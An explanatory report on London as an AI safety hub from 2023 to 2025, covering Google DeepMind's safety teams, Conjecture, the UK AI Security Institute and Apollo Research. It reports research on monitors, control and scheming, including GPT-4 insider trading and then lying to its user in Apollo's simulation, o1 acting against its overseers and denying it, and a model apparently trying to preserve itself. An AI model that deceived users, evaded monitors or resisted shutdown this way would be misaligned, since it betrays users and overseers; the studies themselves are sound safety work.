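# London as an AI safety hub, 2023 to 2025

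## AI safety work already in London: Google DeepMind and Conjecture

Between 2023 and 2025, London became a hub for AI safety research, with employers hiring for it, programmes training newcomers, funding for both, and people who moved between these places, taking their methods and contacts with them. AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, whether through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Alignment is the part of this work aimed at making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Researchers also run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, especially where that could be dangerous. Others work on interpretability, trying to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings.

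At the start of 2023, Google DeepMind and Conjecture already employed people to work on AI safety in London. Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories, had employed safety researchers for about a decade. Conjecture was a start-up that had announced its plans less than a year earlier.

### How DeepMind's safety teams grew

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, the year after Legg and Hassabis met as researchers at University College London. Their goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. According to a September 2023 TIME profile, Legg has led the company's technical AGI safety team ever since.

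Legg said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023 that DeepMind "always had an AGI safety group", but that its first hire came in "2013 or so". The hire had already published on AGI safety but, according to Legg, would only work on it part-time because he feared that dropping his work on AI capabilities would hurt his career.

A recognisable team appeared around 2016, when Business Insider reported that Victoria Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega had joined the safety group. Krakovna had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a Boston organisation concerned with existential risks, and Leike was also a research associate at the philosopher Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford. In 2017 the three, with Legg and others, released a set of small simulated worlds for testing whether learning agents behave safely. In each world, the agent pursues a visible reward, while a second, hidden score measures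 whether it did what the designers wanted. An agent might collect the full reward but also find a way to avoid being switched off. The two standard agents the team tried did poorly. In September 2018 the team started a public research blog, which Krakovna announced under her forum name, Vika (2018), in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. The blog's first post divided the field into specification (asking for the right thing), robustness (still doing it when conditions change) and assurance (being able to check).

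By early 2023 DeepMind had three main AI safety teams. Rohin Shah led the Alignment team, which ran many small projects on topics such as interpretability and what happens when a system learns the wrong goal from correct training. Geoffrey Irving led Scalable Alignment, which tried the more promising methods on the largest language models available. Allan Dafoe's Strategy and Governance team worked on institutions and, with the Alignment team, on tests for dangerous capabilities. When the two alignment teams recruited in 2022, every post was in London, and DeepMind expected successful applicants from abroad to move there.

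Two changes then weakened the tie to the city. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its AI laboratory in California. In early 2024 the company regrouped its safety work into one organisation under Anca Dragan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Irving had by then left for the UK government's AI Safety Institute (AISI), UKTN (2024) reported. It also reported that, in a related move, Google was transferring its responsible AI teams into DeepMind so that safety research would feed more directly into development.

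*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) describes the new structure. The AGI Safety and Alignment team included the long-term alignment researchers and a newer group, Frontier Safety, which tests the company's most capable models for dangerous abilities. Gemini Safety handled safety training for the current Gemini models, and a third team, Voices of All in Alignment, studied how to align AI with people whose values differ. Dragan, Shah, Dafoe and Dave Orr led the AGI team, with Legg as its executive sponsor.

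These teams were small. Shah estimated that the AGI alignment and Frontier Safety groups had 30 to 50 people in total in 2024, depending on who is counted, excluding colleagues who worked on the safety of existing products. Shah and colleagues reported that the groups grew by 39% in 2023 and a further 37% in the first part of 2024. That nearly doubled their size, so they probably had 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023. Legg told TIME that an internal AGI discussion group of about 600 people made up a quarter of DeepMind's employees, which implies a staff of around 2,400. On those figures, AGI safety specialists were one or two per cent of the staff.

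It is harder to say how many of them worked in London. The 2022 posts were all in London, but a later advert on Built In, *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety / AGI Safety & Alignment*, which was removed in February 2025, let applicants choose between London, Zurich, New York, Mountain View and San Francisco. London's share very likely fell even as the total rose.

### What the teams worked on

Much of DeepMind's alignment research concerns scalable oversight, which the company now calls amplified oversight. It studies how people can supervise a system whose work they cannot check unaided. In one proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge picks the winner, in the hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending it.

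The debate results by 2024 were discouraging. In some experiments the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Theory suggests that a good debate should then help the judge about as much as seeing the information directly, but Shah and colleagues found that it helped significantly less. When judge and debaters had the same information, weak judges did no better with a debate than without one. The method depends on stronger debaters leading to more accurate verdicts, and there was only limited evidence that they did. The team attributed the results to the models being bad at judging, since the arguments seemed good. That may be right, but it was a qualitative impression, and by July 2026 the team had not published the later experiments that could settle it.

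There was also progress on theory. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard ones and hide the error among them, so that an honest opponent knows something is wrong but cannot find it. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe prover-estimator debate, a protocol designed to counter this. The opponent assigns a probability to each sub-claim instead of having to pick one to attack. The dishonest debater must then identify an unreasonable probability, which its own obfuscation prevents it from doing.

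The team committed heavily to sparse autoencoders in its interpretability research, then publicly withdrew from most of that work. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that re-express the numbers inside a language model as a combination of a few "features" chosen from a very large set. The hope is that each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise. In 2024 DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of sparse autoencoders for every layer of two of its open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Most university groups can't afford to train such a collection, and the team chose models small enough for academics to work with but large enough to behave in interesting ways.

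In March 2025 the same team reported that sparse autoencoders had mostly failed to help with practical tasks. In a test of detecting harmful intent in users' requests, methods built on sparse autoencoders did worse than a linear probe, which is about the simplest classifier one can train on a model's internal activity. The researchers shifted most of their effort to what Shah and Farquhar call a pragmatic approach, which means picking a concrete safety problem and measuring whether looking inside the model helps with it. Probes later became part of Google's defences against misuse of Gemini. The team also investigated a case where a model seemed to be trying to preserve itself, and traced the behaviour to ambiguous instructions. DeepMind continued some work on the older tools, extending them to the Gemma 3 models in its Gemma Scope 2 release.

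Testing for dangerous capabilities became DeepMind's third large programme. A suite it published in March 2024 covered persuasion and deception, cyber-security, self-proliferation (whether a model could acquire resources and copy itself) and a model's reasoning about its own situation. The researchers ran it on Gemini 1.0 and found no strong dangerous capabilities, though they reported early warning signs. Shah and colleagues considered it the broadest suite published up to then. Later evaluations tested how good models are at stealth and at recognising their circumstances, both of which a model would need to get round its overseers.

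DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, is meant to ensure that the company acts on the results of its evaluations. It sets "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model could do severe harm without precautions, and links them to security measures and limits on deployment. Anthropic and OpenAI already had policies of this type. Adopting one was harder at Google, because the company puts its models into many products, each with its own team to persuade. Critics observed that the first version contained no commitments. Shah and colleagues agreed, but said the science was too young for commitments and argued that what counts is whether the work gets done.

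Three revisions had followed by July 2026. The second version, in February 2025, specified the protection needed at each capability level and added a section on misalignment, which according to Shah and Farquhar no other company's framework had at the time. The third, in September 2025, added harmful manipulation as a risk. Version 3.1 added a lower tier of thresholds, with lighter obligations, for less severe dangers.

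In 2024 the team admitted that its separate bets did not add up to a systematic way of addressing risk. Even perfect oversight during training might not be enough, since a system can behave differently in situations that training did not cover. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long paper published in April 2025, attempted to provide a systematic approach. It sorts severe risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on the first two because developers' technical work can do the most to reduce them. It proposes security, restricted access and monitoring to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would abuse them. For misalignment, it proposes two lines of defence. Developers first try to train a model to pursue the right goals, using methods such as debate. They then build monitors and restrictions to contain the model in case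 this training has failed.

Monitors are usually AI models too, which creates a further problem. In the post that accompanied the paper, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that a monitor should detect when its judgement of an action's safety is uncertain, and then reject the action or pass it on for further review. The post also describes MONA, a training method that rewards an agent for each step separately instead of for the final outcome. The overseer approves steps that look likely to help later, so training still encourages the agent to plan ahead where people can follow the plan. The agent gets no reward for a scheme spread over several steps, even one that the overseer would never have noticed.

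Since then the team has placed considerable emphasis on reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before giving an answer. Many researchers had dismissed this text as unreliable. Shah and Farquhar reply that the unfaithful cases tend to involve easy tasks, which the model could have answered without any working. On a hard task the model needs the working to succeed, so the text should contain the relevant information, and the team's experiments supported this. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee people can understand the information. They also believe that their work moved the wider field towards preserving readable reasoning. This is the team's own assessment, but the position paper on the subject had co-authors from a range of organisations.

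### The parliamentarians' complaint and the agreement with AISI

In 2024 Shah and colleagues took pride in "currently setting the bar on transparency around evaluations". A year later Google was defending its transparency on evaluations. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it had signed voluntary commitments that included publishing information about the risks of its frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document, a short model card, some weeks later.

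In August 2025, sixty UK parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul pledge. Neither the letter nor the pledge had legal force. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous safety checks, including by AISI and other outside testers. The point about testing does not really address the complaint, because the signatories wanted the results published when a model is released, and a thoroughly tested model can still reach millions of users before any results are public.

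DeepMind had closer relations with AISI. In December 2025 DeepMind and the institute, renamed the AI Security Institute that February, signed a memorandum of understanding on research, extending a partnership that had mainly consisted of testing models. DeepMind agreed to share access to models, data and ideas, and the two planned joint work on monitoring chains of thought, on how models can harm users' wellbeing while following instructions, and on the effects of AI on the economy. Shah and Farquhar mention one collaboration with AISI, a study of what makes it hard in practice to monitor AI agents that may be untrustworthy. Being in London makes such collaboration easier because staff from both organisations can meet in person without travelling far.

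By late 2026 the laboratory's leadership had shifted towards California. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August to become chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running the unit. Kavukcuoglu had moved to California earlier in the year, and The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) describes an effort to gather Gemini's leaders there. Google maintains that London is still an important hub. Hassabis is staying in the city, where the company has unveiled a new office.

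Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that a responsibility team of about 90 people would leave DeepMind in early September for the part of Google that handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models. Despite the headline, this team is separate from the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which in July had described itself as DeepMind's main group for technical work on existential risk and was advertising jobs. In April 2024, Google had made the opposite move, bringing responsibility staff into DeepMind because, it said, it wanted them near the people building the models.

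### Conjecture

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in late 2021 and announced it in April 2022. They and most of their first employees came from EleutherAI, an online volunteer group that had built large language models and given them away when the big laboratories kept theirs private. Conjecture raised about $10 million in venture capital. Conjecture (2022) said its backers included the Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

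Most alignment groups outside the large laboratories relied on grants. Conjecture's founders instead wanted a company that sold products, because they thought investment would let them grow faster. They said they did not intend to advance the frontier of AI capabilities and did not expect to need to. They also kept research private by default and reviewed each piece before release, because they feared it might help others build more dangerous systems. The policy is defensible, but it made the company's work hard for outsiders to judge.

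Conjecture's first research directions were new ways of thinking about language models, scalable interpretability, and the history and philosophy of alignment, according to Chin Ze Shen's *Conjecture (org)*. In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published an influential interim report from Conjecture on sparse autoencoders, well before DeepMind's Gemma Scope. Sharkey soon left to help found Apollo Research, another London organisation.

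In February 2023 Conjecture changed course and made "cognitive emulation" its main safety proposal. The aim, according to a company summary reproduced by Longterm Wiki, was "to build predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". Bounding a system means knowing in advance what it will not be able to do. Leahy and Alfour objected that nobody can guarantee this for large language models, because their makers do not understand how they produce answers and the models may turn out to have abilities nobody looked for. A cognitive emulation would instead solve problems by steps like those of human reasoning. It would use language models only for small, well-understood pieces of the work, and its operators could inspect how the pieces fit together. Such a system should make the sort of mistakes that people make, which people have long experience of managing.

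The proposal is attractive because it does not require solving alignment first. A system whose limits are known could be useful, perhaps even for alignment research, without anyone having to trust its goals. The difficulty is deciding how small the individual pieces should be. If they are weak, the whole may not be able to compete with an ordinary model that works the problem out in its own way, and if they are strong, they bring back the opaque reasoning that the design was meant to exclude. The proposal also faces a commercial problem, because customers can buy the ordinary model instead. Answering these doubts would have required a working demonstration, but the February 2023 post only set out a direction.

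Conjecture also helped other people get started in London. In 2022 it ran Refine, an incubator where Adam Shimi, one of its early employees, supported newcomers who had unusual research ideas. Conjecture gave early help to the London end of MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors. This was generous for a young company still looking for its own product, and few other organisations in the city were able to do it at the time.

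In 2023, two anonymous critics posted an assessment of Conjecture on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that many people in AI safety read. They judged its research weak for the money spent, doubted that the founders had a convincing plan for conflicts between profit and safety, and advised researchers to prefer other employers. They had shown Conjecture a draft and published its response with the post. Conjecture had already abandoned some of the projects they criticized to work on cognitive emulation. The concern about profit was harder to dismiss because it applied to any safety company funded by venture capital.

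Conjecture's most visible offshoot is ControlAI, a political campaign group founded in 2023 by Andrea Miotti, who had worked on policy at the company. Leahy became one of its advisers. ControlAI wants binding law rather than voluntary commitments like those made in Seoul, and has campaigned mostly by briefing politicians individually. By December 2025, more than 100 UK parliamentarians had publicly backed its call for regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

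## The Frontier AI Taskforce, the Bletchley Park summit and the AI Safety Institute

The UK government started hiring AI safety researchers in 2023 and within three years was one of their largest employers in London. In April 2023 it committed an initial £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. In June it appointed Ian Hogarth as chair. Hogarth was a technology investor who had founded the start-up Songkick and co-written a yearly report on the state of AI since 2018. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the taskforce was modelled on the country's Vaccine Taskforce, and Hogarth would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. He agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety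 tools for them.

The £100 million also covered the Taskforce's work to find new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthen the country's AI capabilities. That work stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology when the safety team became AISI in November 2023. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the department nevertheless counted the whole sum when it claimed to fund AI safety more generously than any other country. It also promised AISI annual funding for the rest of the decade, as long as the need continued. AISI, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, says its budget was £66 million a year by 2026.

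### From one researcher to over 100 technical staff

When Hogarth arrived, the department had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join in April and had three years of experience in the field. Hogarth decided to track progress by adding up the research team's years of experience in frontier AI. After 11 weeks, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), as the body now called itself, reported a total of over 50 in its first progress report. It reported 150 in its second, on 30 October (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Hogarth (2024) gave the January 2024 total as 168 in *AI Safety Institute*.

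These numbers show that the state was hiring people who already knew the field, which partly rebuts the claim by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, in May 2023 that nobody in government could get this technology right. They are much less useful for judging how much work the team could do. One professor with fifteen years of experience adds as much to the total as five people with three years each, and the total doesn't separate full-time staff from people like Yarin Gal, the Taskforce's research director, who kept a post at Oxford.

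The reports also never defined frontier experience. AISI had 23 technical researchers in February 2024, so if the 168 years were theirs, they averaged about seven years each. OpenAI had not released its first GPT model seven years earlier, so the count probably included a good deal of older machine-learning research. The total does not measure turnover either. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic whose arrival the Taskforce announced in September 2023, had returned to academia and advocacy by February. Rumman Chowdhury, whom the Taskforce announced in October as an expert on AI's social harms, had also stepped back by then.

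Headcount is a better guide. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, reported over 30 technical researchers, and by 2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff. The later figure may include engineers whom the earlier one left out. Even so, it is at least twice the headcount of DeepMind's AGI safety groups in 2024, which may have grown since.

### Recruiting against the laboratories

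The Taskforce described itself as "a start-up inside government", but it had to follow the same Treasury spending controls and conflict-of-interest rules as the rest of its department. Hogarth wrote that persuading leading researchers to join was the hardest part of the job. Pay in machine learning had risen sharply, and the big laboratories also offered prestige and the chance to learn from other experts. He wrote that the Taskforce could not compete on pay but could attract researchers through its mission.

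He also tried to give government researchers the resources they would have had at a laboratory. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised the Taskforce deep access to their models. The Taskforce helped to launch Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, to provide computing power. Ollie Ilott, who had run the prime minister's domestic private office, joined as director to lead the civil servants.

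The first recruits had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and American safety organisations such as Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's work on AGI governance, joined in October 2023 and became AISI's chief technology officer the following year. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, joined in early 2024 to lead research on AI's effects on society.

AISI had to change how it applied civil service rules to hire fast enough. The law normally requires fair and open competition for government posts, but sought-after AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying. AISI took this problem to the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, in 2024. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the two piloted "class approvals", which let AISI fill a small number of posts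 of an agreed type without an open competition. In return, AISI had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on its appointments. The Commission later raised the limit and offered the method to other organisations.

The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists senior appointments, including a head of testing at AISI on a 24-month temporary appointment. Short appointments suit people who plan to return to industry or a university, but they also mean AISI has to keep recruiting.

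AISI's pay is high for the civil service. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, AISI*, an advert for posts in London, offered £85,000 to £135,000 depending on seniority. At the lowest level, only £42,495 of this was basic salary, and the rest was a "technical talent allowance". The employer's pension contribution added nearly 29%. The institute's *Director AISI* gave a range of £100,000 to £162,500, so a senior scientist could earn more than a director on the lowest salary.

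Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI's salaries are lower than the private sector's, as Hogarth had conceded three years earlier. None of them gives a figure for the gap, and a fair comparison would have to include the company shares that laboratories often add to salaries.

The research scientist posts also came without visa sponsorship, so applicants already needed the right to work in the UK. This restriction was awkward for an institute that wanted the best people in the world, and it made researchers already in London, including graduates of the city's training programmes, more valuable to AISI. Staff had to spend 40 to 60% of their time in the office or at another work site, which kept most of them within reach of the city.

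### Why Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind

In July 2023, a potential recruit told Hogarth and Rajkumar that they might hire some good people, but perhaps never someone like Geoffrey Irving. Irving, then at DeepMind, was the researcher most closely associated with the debate method. He joined AISI as a research director in April 2024 and later became its chief scientist.

Irving gives two main reasons in *Why I joined AISI*. He thought safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI itself. Every technical approach still had major problems to solve before anyone could rely on it, and researchers had known about many of those problems for years. He also thought competition pushed people at the laboratories to put speed before caution, though most of them meant well. Governments that understood the risks could help companies coordinate on safer decisions.

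His other reason was that very few senior researchers did technical work connected to policy, so he expected to achieve more at AISI than on a laboratory's safety team. All but one of the people he consulted agreed. He also described the move as a personal relief, because safety work inside a laboratory can speed up AI progress as well as make AI safer. He thought this tradeoff was often worth making but found it uncomfortable day to day.

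Irving wrote this partly to attract applicants, so he was unlikely to dwell on the drawbacks. But his reasons are specific, don't depend on pay, and would apply to many other senior safety researchers at the laboratories. At AISI he has worked mainly on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a given system is safe enough. These cover models ranging from those too weak to do severe harm to those whose goals might be dangerous.

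### What the summit changed in London

The AI Safety Summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre in Milton Keynes, about 50 miles from London. The summit affected London mainly by giving the Taskforce a deadline.

The summit deadline appears to have helped the Taskforce recruit. By its own figures, the team added about 100 years of experience in the seven weeks before the summit and only 18 in the next three months, when Hogarth was consolidating the team. In September he had told potential applicants that the approaching summit made this a critical moment to influence AI safety. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* describes two engineering posts the Taskforce was advertising just before the event.

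The summit opened with ten-minute demonstrations by the Taskforce on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. The Taskforce had signed up 11 partner organisations by the end of October to prepare its research. Most were American, but they also included the London companies Faculty and Advai, and Apollo Research. Apollo contributed a demonstration and later held a contract with AISI. By February 2024 there were more than 20 partners.

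Hogarth also credits the summit with the decision to make the Taskforce permanent as AISI, but he is only partly right. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the institute on 26 October, a week before the delegates met, and launched it on the summit's second day. The summit gave the government an occasion for a large announcement and probably hastened the decision, but the talks did not produce it.

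Companies had promised the Taskforce access to their models in June. At Bletchley, nine of them agreed that governments should test their next models before and after release, and AISI had begun testing unreleased models by February.

The government also wanted a lasting local effect. The department's founding paper said AISI would establish the UK as "a global hub for safety research". Cavanaugh and Camilleri believe an ecosystem grew up around AISI and the summit. They name Apollo, Faculty and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, and credit the ecosystem with 12,500 jobs. They overstate this, because Faculty and the think tank existed years before the summit, and the jobs figure covers AI assurance across the UK, a much broader business than research on frontier models.

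OpenAI also chose London too early for the summit to be the reason. OpenAI (2023) announced on 28 June that its first office outside the United States would be in London. This was four months before the summit and only three weeks after the government had said it would host one, and companies usually take longer than that to choose a city. OpenAI gave London's talent and technology industry as its reasons, although it also said it looked forward to working with policy makers.

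Anthropic opened its first London office in the same year, according to *Anthropic Plots Major London Expansion*. By spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had around 200 people in the city. Eastern Eye reported that OpenAI planned space for over 500 people and Anthropic for 800. Government policy played a larger part in this later growth, since ministers had courted Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon. Only some of these employees work on safety. OpenAI planned from the start to hire for sales as well as research and engineering.

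Shortly before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, signed an open letter calling it a missed opportunity. They said it was a closed event preoccupied with remote dangers, and that it marginalised the workers and communities that AI already affected most. The government replied that civil society would be represented, and it did make societal harm one of the four demonstration themes. But the other three themes were all about the most advanced models, so the complaint about balance remained largely unanswered.

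### Inspect, research grants and a second office

In May 2024 AISI released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, free for anyone to use. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to attempt them and a scoring method. The software then runs the test and records what happened, so another group can repeat it on a different model. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) mentions several additions, including tools for testing hacking skills and for experiments on controlling AI agents.

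Several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use Inspect. A common tool makes it easier for London's evaluators to change jobs or work together. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that Inspect also gives British companies an advantage, since they can hire people already trained on it and can work with the team that develops it.

AISI also offers more than £15 million in grants for outside research, and Beaumont reports that its funding programmes attracted thousands of proposals. Researchers around the world can apply, so London receives only part of the benefit. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather AISI did not become a research funder, because its technical staff are its scarcest asset and it should save them for work nobody else can do. Their worry is reasonable, but experienced researchers are also the people best able to judge which proposals deserve money.

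When AISI released Inspect, it announced an office in San Francisco. It wanted to work closely with the American government and to recruit on both sides of the Atlantic. In doing so, it tacitly accepted that some of the people it needed would not move to London.

### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would have a new team on criminal misuse.

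A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from AISI's scope. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute objected to AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, arguing that frontier models have weaknesses that make them risky in national security work. Rachovitsa, in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, argues that AISI now deals only with security, and notes that it replaced the phrase "societal impacts" with the vaguer "societal resilience".

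Kyle called the change "the logical next step", according to the ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established*. Hogarth replied that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security", as the journalist Raywood reported. This is partly true, since the Taskforce's first advisory board included the deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. But the founding paper had also promised to evaluate biased outputs, discrimination, privacy harms and effects on democracy, so the critics are right that the government dropped part of the original remit.

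Rachovitsa overstates how much AISI dropped when it was renamed. It still listed alignment, loss of control and AI's influence on people among its research areas afterwards, and in 2025 it published a study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants. The renaming changed little for researchers who worry about loss of control, but it gave those who study bias and fairness more reason to work elsewhere.

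In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science and technology department. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, and the Cabinet Office's core functions now belong to a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. That office also houses a new AI Taskforce, which sets overall strategy and is unrelated to Hogarth's earlier taskforce. Leung became AISI's vice-chair and the new taskforce's security adviser that September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

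### Testing without legal powers

The move brought AISI closer to the prime minister but gave it no power to demand models from companies, whose consent it has depended on from the beginning. According to its founding paper, AISI was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe and would bear no responsibility for decisions to release one. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the government would give AISI statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That principle suits a hiring tool or a medical device better than a frontier model that AISI wants to examine before anyone uses it.

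The voluntary system produced results. AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025, and its work with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens of weaknesses in their safeguards against biological misuse. But the government also wants other things from these companies. On the day of the renaming it announced an agreement with Anthropic on public services (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*), and it later sought the company's investment in London. This may make ministers slow to press a company that withholds a model.

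In September 2026 the White House asked the American laboratories to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should rely less on testing unreleased models and do more to build up British testing companies. New legal powers would have been of limited use in this dispute. Parliament can require a company to submit a model before selling it in Britain, but it would struggle to make an American company hand one over earlier against the US government's wishes.

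## Apollo Research and independent testing of AI models

Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deception, depends on the laboratories' consent, as AISI does. It launched on 29 May 2023, when the government had funded its Taskforce but not yet appointed a chair. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, grew up in Nuremberg and moved to Britain to work on AI safety. The first members also included Lee Sharkey and, briefly, Beren Millidge, both from Conjecture. When Prospect magazine interviewed Hobbhahn shortly before the Bletchley summit, he was 27 and Apollo was working from a shared office in Whitechapel.

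### The case for testing for deception

In its launch statement, Apollo Research (2023) argued that many catastrophic scenarios pass through a stage in which a model appears aligned but is not, so a way of detecting this would help against many of them. A laboratory could then hold back a deceptive model, researchers could quickly find out whether a new training method had worked, and lawmakers would have actual failures to examine.

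Apollo also believed that detecting deception was feasible. It planned to test models for deception as a whole and for the abilities deception requires, such as a model's awareness of its own situation. It would combine these behavioural tests with interpretability and offer laboratories external audits of their models.

Apollo made a weaker case that the problem was tractable than that it was important. It expected sufficiently capable models to fool every behavioural test, so its plan ultimately relied on interpretability, which it admitted was not yet good enough to use on the most advanced models.

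Online commenters on the announcement also had doubts. One asked why Apollo thought deception was the most important and most tractable problem. Another suspected that a test convincing enough to make people act might come too late for them to respond. Someone else asked what should happen after a model failed a test, and Apollo agreed that the field had neglected this question. Another concern was that the research itself could produce a dangerous model or a blueprint for one. Apollo considered this plausible and promised to demonstrate dangerous abilities only in controlled settings.

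One exchange with a reader anticipated much of Apollo's later work. The reader asked whether Apollo would test models' ability to deceive or their tendency to do so. Apollo replied that it would start by giving models a lot of help to deceive, then gradually reduce the help and see whether the deception continued.

### The trading demonstration

For the summit, Apollo ran a simulation in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's best public model, acted as a stock trader. Fortune (2023) reported that the model played "Alpha", a system investing for the fictional company WhiteStone Inc.

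The BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers* describes the scenario, in which supposed employees told the model that the company was struggling and needed good results. They also gave it a tip about a coming merger and warned that trading on such information was illegal. The model acknowledged that it should not use the tip. After another message about the company's finances, it wrote that failing to act seemed riskier than insider trading, and it bought the shares. When asked, it denied having used inside information.

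The researchers had put the model under pressure but had not told it to lie, and they said it behaved this way consistently when they repeated the test. Hobbhahn told the BBC that they had needed to search a little for scenarios of this kind, which he found "a little bit soothing". He said models would not act like this in most situations, and he called the deception "more of an accident" than a plot. The experiment showed that a publicly available model could deceive its user without instructions to do so, but not how often that happens in ordinary use, because the researchers had searched for a scenario that would produce it.

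The demonstration made Apollo Research, then five months old, widely known. In a review of its first year, Apollo Research (2024) listed coverage by the BBC and Bloomberg, a statement by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio to a US Senate forum, and a speech by Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Hobbhahn said that the result did not change OpenAI's views much.

AISI later contracted Apollo to help build tests of deceptive abilities. The demonstration probably helped Apollo win this work, but Apollo was already a Taskforce partner and had published policy advice, *Recommendations For The Next Stages Of The Frontier AI Taskforce*, in October 2023.

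### Growth and setbacks in the first year

Apollo grew from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months. It had seven philanthropic funding sources and two commercial contracts, and it aimed to keep at least six months' spending in reserve. Money was still short, and its leaders spent much of their time raising funds. They could not match the salaries that good candidates expected or make firm offers quickly, and some of the people Apollo wanted to hire or keep went to industry.

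Apollo Research's interpretability team spent about nine months developing a new framework and a method based on it, the Local Interaction Basis. The method re-expresses a network's internal activity to make the features that matter to its computation stand out, with each feature interacting with only a few others. The results were mostly negative. Apollo still thought the theory useful, but concluded that it had moved to large models before it knew enough about how the method worked on toy models.

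Like Conjecture, and for the same reason, Apollo kept its interpretability work private for the first six months. The lack of outside feedback was a bigger drawback than it had expected, and it was later unsure whether the decision had been right. Another project was meant to show, from start to finish, how training a model on outcomes could make it deceptive, but Apollo had to narrow the project to a small part of the original question.

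At launch, Apollo had planned to rely on interpretability to catch models that behavioural tests would miss. After these setbacks, it had to do most of its testing without interpretability.

### What the scheming studies measured

From August 2024, OpenAI included Apollo's findings in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes about its models. Apollo judged GPT-4o unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. A model is scheming when it secretly pursues aims other than those it was given while appearing to comply. A month later, Apollo found that o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, had the basic abilities needed for simple scheming.

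In December 2024 Apollo published a study that tested six frontier models for "in-context" scheming. In this kind of scheming, a model learns its goal, and that its developers want something else, from the material it is given rather than from its training. Apollo says in *Scheming research* that several of the models could scheme when "strongly nudged to pursue a goal". Futurism quoted figures from the system card for OpenAI's o1 showing that the model acted against its overseers in 5% of cases in one test and 2% in another. It also tended to deny this when questioned.

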